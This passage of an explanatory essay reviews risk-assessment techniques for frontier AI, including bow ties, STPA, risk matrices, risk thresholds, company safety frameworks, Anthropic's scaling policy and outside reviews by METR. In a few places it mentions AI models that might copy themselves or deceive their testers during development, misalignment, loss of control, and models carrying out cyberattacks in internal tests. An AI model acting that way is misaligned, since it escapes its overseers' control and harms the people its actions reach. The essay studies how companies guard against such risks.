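Koessler and Schuett left out fault trees, event trees and FMEA partly because these techniques may be too simple for AI catastrophes. A tree models only events that either happen or don't, in chains that run in one direction. Yet they recommend the bow tie, which they describe as involving both fault trees and event trees, and they acknowledge that it ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls.

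They justify the exception by saying that a bow tie focuses on controls and includes the continuing work that maintains them. These are real differences from a bare tree, but they don't make the bow tie less simple. The focus on controls would also have favoured layers of protection analysis, which deals almost entirely with controls. In that technique, analysts follow one cause to one consequence and estimate the probability that each independent control in between will fail. Koessler and Schuett excluded it for the same reasons as event trees.

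Overlap is a better defence, since staff who have drawn a bow tie have already listed the causes and consequences that would go into the trees. But a basic bow tie has no gates. It draws each cause as a separate path to the event, so it can't show that the event requires both the battery to malfunction and the ventilation to fail. Many AI catastrophes would require several things to go wrong together, and for those the AND gate seems too useful to give up. Koessler and Schuett concede that variations of fault and event trees "may be very useful".

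Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, go further and set aside fault trees, event trees, FMEA and bow ties, citing the review. The review is an odd source for rejecting bow ties, since it recommends them. But Carlucci and colleagues also argue that trees and bow ties need an identifiable event to start from, and that people might lose control of AI systems gradually, without any such event. This is a good reason not to rely on a bow tie for that risk, but it isn't a reason to avoid using one for events with a clear beginning, such as a customer exceeding a usage limit.

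Carlucci and colleagues studied an imaginary but typical AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They applied STPA and two other methods. Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) is a way to look for gaps in a plan for controlling a system, and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is a way to study how ordinary variations in people's work combine.

The clearest findings came from STECA, which the team applied to developers' published safety frameworks and related documents and laws. It produced about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. For four tasks, the documents named nobody as responsible:

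- looking after the policies on access
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising the results each quarter
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents

The documents also identified someone who could expand a model's deployment, but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it.

A fault tree probably would not have revealed these gaps, because no part of the system had failed. That supports looking at the whole system, but it is weaker support for STPA, since the gaps were not found using STPA. A simple table listing who is responsible for each task might also have revealed them.

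Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from public documents, so companies may have assigned these tasks internally without saying so. They also acknowledge that the methods depend on judgement, so other analysts could draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They did not rank the hazards because they had no operational data on likelihood or severity, though a company with a limited budget would still have to rank them.

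Touzet and colleagues want companies to map the routes to harm with structured techniques such as fault and event trees, and then add numerical estimates that account for dependence between events. One way to do this is with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link events and each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. In the battery example, an arrow would run from the battery to the valves, and the valves' probability would rise from 0.2 to 1 whenever the battery malfunctions. Touzet and colleagues admit that the choice of arrows is a strong assumption and difficult to check.

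The Three Mile Island accident involved a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. Analysts had struggled to predict such a sequence with traditional methods, which tested a plant's design against a fixed set of accidents. The newer, tree-based probabilistic methods were well suited to modelling it, so trees can handle at least some interactions between people and machines.

Leveson and Thomas object that probabilities make sense only for failures that occur at random, and that software and people don't fail that way. A worn valve might stick once in a thousand uses, but the Warsaw software would have delayed the brakes every time the same conditions arose. An analyst could still estimate how often aircraft land in such conditions, but it is harder to notice beforehand that the software would delay the brakes in them, and STPA is better suited to finding such problems.

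The two sides are closer than their choice of methods suggests. Touzet and colleagues also describe STPA as well suited to complex systems of people and technology, and both papers have authors from the organisation SaferAI. An AI company could reasonably use STPA to look for dependencies and then add any it finds to a fault tree.

The company could do this even if it did not trust any of the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues describe the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight. Its engineers use fault and event trees to trace how disasters could happen, but certification requires evidence from observations, measurements or tests rather than probabilities, which nobody can verify. An AI company that followed this example would use the tree to find which safeguards depend on the same software, staff or data, then switch off the shared part in a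 test to see which safeguards still worked.

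## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable and acting on the answer

After examining the causes of a risk and the safeguards against it, a company has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. Koessler and Schuett suggest checklists for decisions that employees make often, and risk matrices for comparing risks.

A checklist is a set of standard questions, sometimes with rules attached. A researcher who wants to publish a paper might have to say whether it could help someone misuse a model or push rivals to move faster. If either answer were yes, the paper would go to a risk team. This involves all staff in evaluating risk, which becomes more useful as a company grows. But busy people may tick the boxes without thinking, and the list covers only risks its writers already had in mind. Open-ended questions help, although they take more expertise to answer. Koessler and Schuett advise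 companies to start with existing checklists, such as one by Hendrycks and Mazeika on how a research project would affect the risk of human extinction.

### Building a risk matrix

A risk matrix has one scale for how bad an event would be and another for how likely it is within a set period, usually with three to five levels each. Each combination of levels has a priority, and the company can attach a rule to each priority, for example that staff must always reduce a top-priority risk.

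Koessler and Schuett suggest two changes to the usual risk matrix. In an AI risk matrix by the safety researcher Khlaaf, a single death counts as "catastrophic", the highest category, so the matrix cannot distinguish a fatal accident from a pandemic. Koessler and Schuett would add a "global" category above it. They would also let companies give consequence more weight than likelihood, because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is very uncertain.

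The matrix below follows both suggestions, with priority I the highest. Its boundaries are only illustrative, and much higher than Khlaaf's.

| Consequence | Below 0.1% a year | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global (1 million deaths or more) | II | I | I | I |
| Catastrophic (100,000 to 1 million) | III | II | I | I |
| Major (1,000 to 100,000) | IV | III | III | II |

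A global risk has top priority here even at the third-highest level of likelihood, while a major risk has only second priority even at the highest level of likelihood.

If nobody can estimate a risk's likelihood, the company can rate its vulnerability to that risk instead. Staff rate vulnerability as high, medium or low, mainly by checking which controls exist and how well they work. A bow tie analysis or STPA can help them do this. They can also consider how fast the harm would unfold. For example, a company that doesn't know how often thieves will try to steal a model can still judge how easily they would succeed. The drawback is that a weakness nobody wants to exploit gets the same rating as one that criminals are already looking for.

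### Where matrices mislead

Suppose one risk has a 9% chance of killing 90,000 people and another has an 11% chance of killing 1,000. Both are major, but they fall on different sides of the 10% boundary, so the first has priority III and the second has priority II. The expected numbers of deaths are:

- 0.09 × 90,000 = 8,100
- 0.11 × 1,000 = 110

The matrix ranks the first risk lower even though its expected toll is about 74 times higher.

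The ranking also depends on how finely staff divide a risk. A 12% chance of a major disaster has priority II as a single entry. If staff instead list it as four pathways that cannot occur together, each with a 3% chance, every entry has priority III, even though the total is still 12%. A manager could therefore avoid a priority II rating by splitting the risk into more entries.

Koessler and Schuett concede the second problem and ask companies to describe all risks at a similar level of detail. They also concede that the categories involve value judgements and that priorities cannot be added together, so two risks of the lowest priority do not necessarily equal one of the next priority up. They do not discuss reversals like the one in the first example, which are harder to prevent because moving the boundary only changes which pairs of risks the matrix ranks wrongly.

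The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made this criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showing that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the more severe risks are also less likely, as one would expect of AI catastrophes. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite Cox's paper when they warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision, especially when used to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

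A matrix is defensible for rough sorting when a company has only verbal judgements, because its staff have no numbers to multiply. Narrower categories would also help. If each row covered a factor of ten, 1,000 and 90,000 deaths would fall in different rows. But a company with numerical estimates from a Delphi panel loses information by turning them into categories, and should at least keep the numbers beside the matrix. Koessler and Schuett's strongest grade seems too generous for a matrix used alone.

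### How much risk is too much

A company could not determine from even a perfect risk matrix which risks are acceptable. The review left that question open. A year later, in June 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguished between two possible answers, risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A company might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, at which the company adds extra safeguards. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but how dangerous a capability is depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared.

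Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models the routes to harm and works out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. After that, it relies mainly on model evaluations. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

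Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for managers to look at an estimate and then declare it acceptable, but it also gives them a reason to want a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about different steps of an attack. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to manipulate the overall estimate.

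Other industries already have numerical risk limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

An AI company could not simply copy these figures, because they limit the risk to one person. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people at random out of eight billion. Each person's yearly risk would be:

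0.02 × 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000025, or 1 in 400,000

Averaged over the world's population, a 2% chance every year of a million deaths gives each person a risk far below the UK's upper limit and only two and a half times the lower one. Yet few people would accept it. Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but these vary by industry and country. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues conclude that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, and that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

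One precedent that does transfer well is the US limit on risk from rocket launches. The US once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later switched to a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. A combined limit would remove the incentive to split one risk into four. AI companies are a long way from having one. Ziosi and colleagues find that the companies' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time. It is not even settled whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

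### When to assess, and making the answer count

Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks at regular intervals and before important decisions. These include decisions to start a training run, whether a small one or the final large one, to train a finished model further, and to test for dangerous capabilities. Waiting until release would be too late for a model that might copy itself or deceive its testers during development.

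Koessler and Schuett advise against relying on any single technique, and each one can be used on different occasions. Before a large training run, staff might use a risk typology to list the risks, a Delphi panel to estimate which dangerous abilities will emerge, a bow tie analysis to check the safeguards, and a risk matrix to rank the remaining risks. Koessler and Schuett also recommend holding workshops with people from several departments and involving experienced risk analysts, because a technique used without skill can create false confidence.

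Koessler and Schuett also warn that it may be easier and cheaper to carry out an assessment than to act on it. They call for structures that make results affect decisions but do not design them. Koessler and colleagues later suggested that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. Someone also needs the authority to reduce a model's deployment, and Carlucci and colleagues found that the documents they studied did not clearly give anyone that authority.

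### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. Many then published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment), and weighted four areas equally.

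| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That score is three times the median.

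No company stated its acceptable risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be acceptable. Google DeepMind tied its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and defined neither part of the phrase. It did better on security, where it matched levels of protection to levels of capability and gave reasons for each. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest capability threshold if safeguards were inadequate. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which Koessler and Schuett had suggested to keep risk assessment up to standard.

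These scores measure what companies wrote down, so they don't reflect good practices that a company left undocumented or commitments that it broke. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The scorers also weren't fully independent. Siméon Campos co-wrote the study and was lead author of the standard it used, and SaferAI had helped the company G42 write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose the work for G42 and publish their reasons for every score, so others can check them.

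Anthropic's score is out of date because the company has since rewritten its framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that in earlier versions the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following if other developers don't. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

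The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. The argument itself also has a problem, because comparing a new model only with rivals' models could let the total risk grow without any company exceeding a limit. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that companies might each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. As a partial check, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a decision to proceed if such a comparison plays a major role in it. Otherwise, the chief executive and an official responsible for the policy decide.

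The new policy comes closer to the review's advice on timing. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its most powerful internal models as well as released ones. Each report must state the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. But because the schedule follows the calendar, a new internal model can be in use for weeks before the public sees an analysis. Anthropic has also missed a deadline before. Its log of policy changes records that it finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026).

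Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models on eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. It's good that evidence changed the rating, but because the ratings aren't defined by numbers, a reader can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

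Capability thresholds have become harder to apply too. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. That weakens the main reason for preferring capability thresholds to risk thresholds, at least for this capability.

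### Which of the ten techniques companies use

Published frameworks contain elements of a few of the ten techniques, rarely under their usual names. Most companies sort risks into two to four domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which is a simple typology. However, Stelling and colleagues found almost no process for discovering risks outside those domains. Meta describes threat scenarios and says it maps the causal pathways to each catastrophic outcome, which resembles scenario analysis and causal mapping. xAI breaks making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps.

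Cohere rates various harms from low to very high on likelihood and severity, the two scales of a risk matrix. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. This is closer to failure modes and effects analysis, which the review rejected. Microsoft had published a risk matrix and an impact assessment checklist for AI by 2022.

No developer appears to have published a full Delphi exercise, cross-impact analysis, fishbone diagram, bow tie or STPA of its own models, though some may use them privately. There is also no evidence that companies took any of these practices from Koessler and Schuett, and Microsoft's certainly came before their review.

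### Laws and outside assessors

Some of these promises now have legal force. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, explain why they are releasing a model, and in some circumstances involve independent assessors. They can express their risk estimates as a matrix or in another format.

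The Code also requires a safety margin. If a company's limit is a 1% chance of some harm and its estimates could be three times too low, it should act when the estimate reaches about 0.3%. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. An awkward side effect is that a company can limit its risk of being fined by promising little. Precise risk thresholds would make a framework more useful to the public, but they would also make the company easier to fine.

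Outside assessors can judge both whether a company kept its commitments and whether its reasoning is sound, but only if they have enough access. Ziosi and colleagues report that tests in which assessors see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks. Deeper access raises concerns about security and trade secrets, and there is no agreed way to balance these concerns against the need for access. Assessors whom a company chooses and pays may also hesitate to criticise it.

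Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR had already seen a private version of the August risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but disagreed about an early warning threshold, which they thought the models had plausibly crossed by then. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

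Anthropic's policy requires an outside review like this if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its main threshold for automated research and significantly redacts the public report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Otherwise, if Anthropic wrongly believes a model is below the threshold, it has no obligation to let an outsider correct the mistake.
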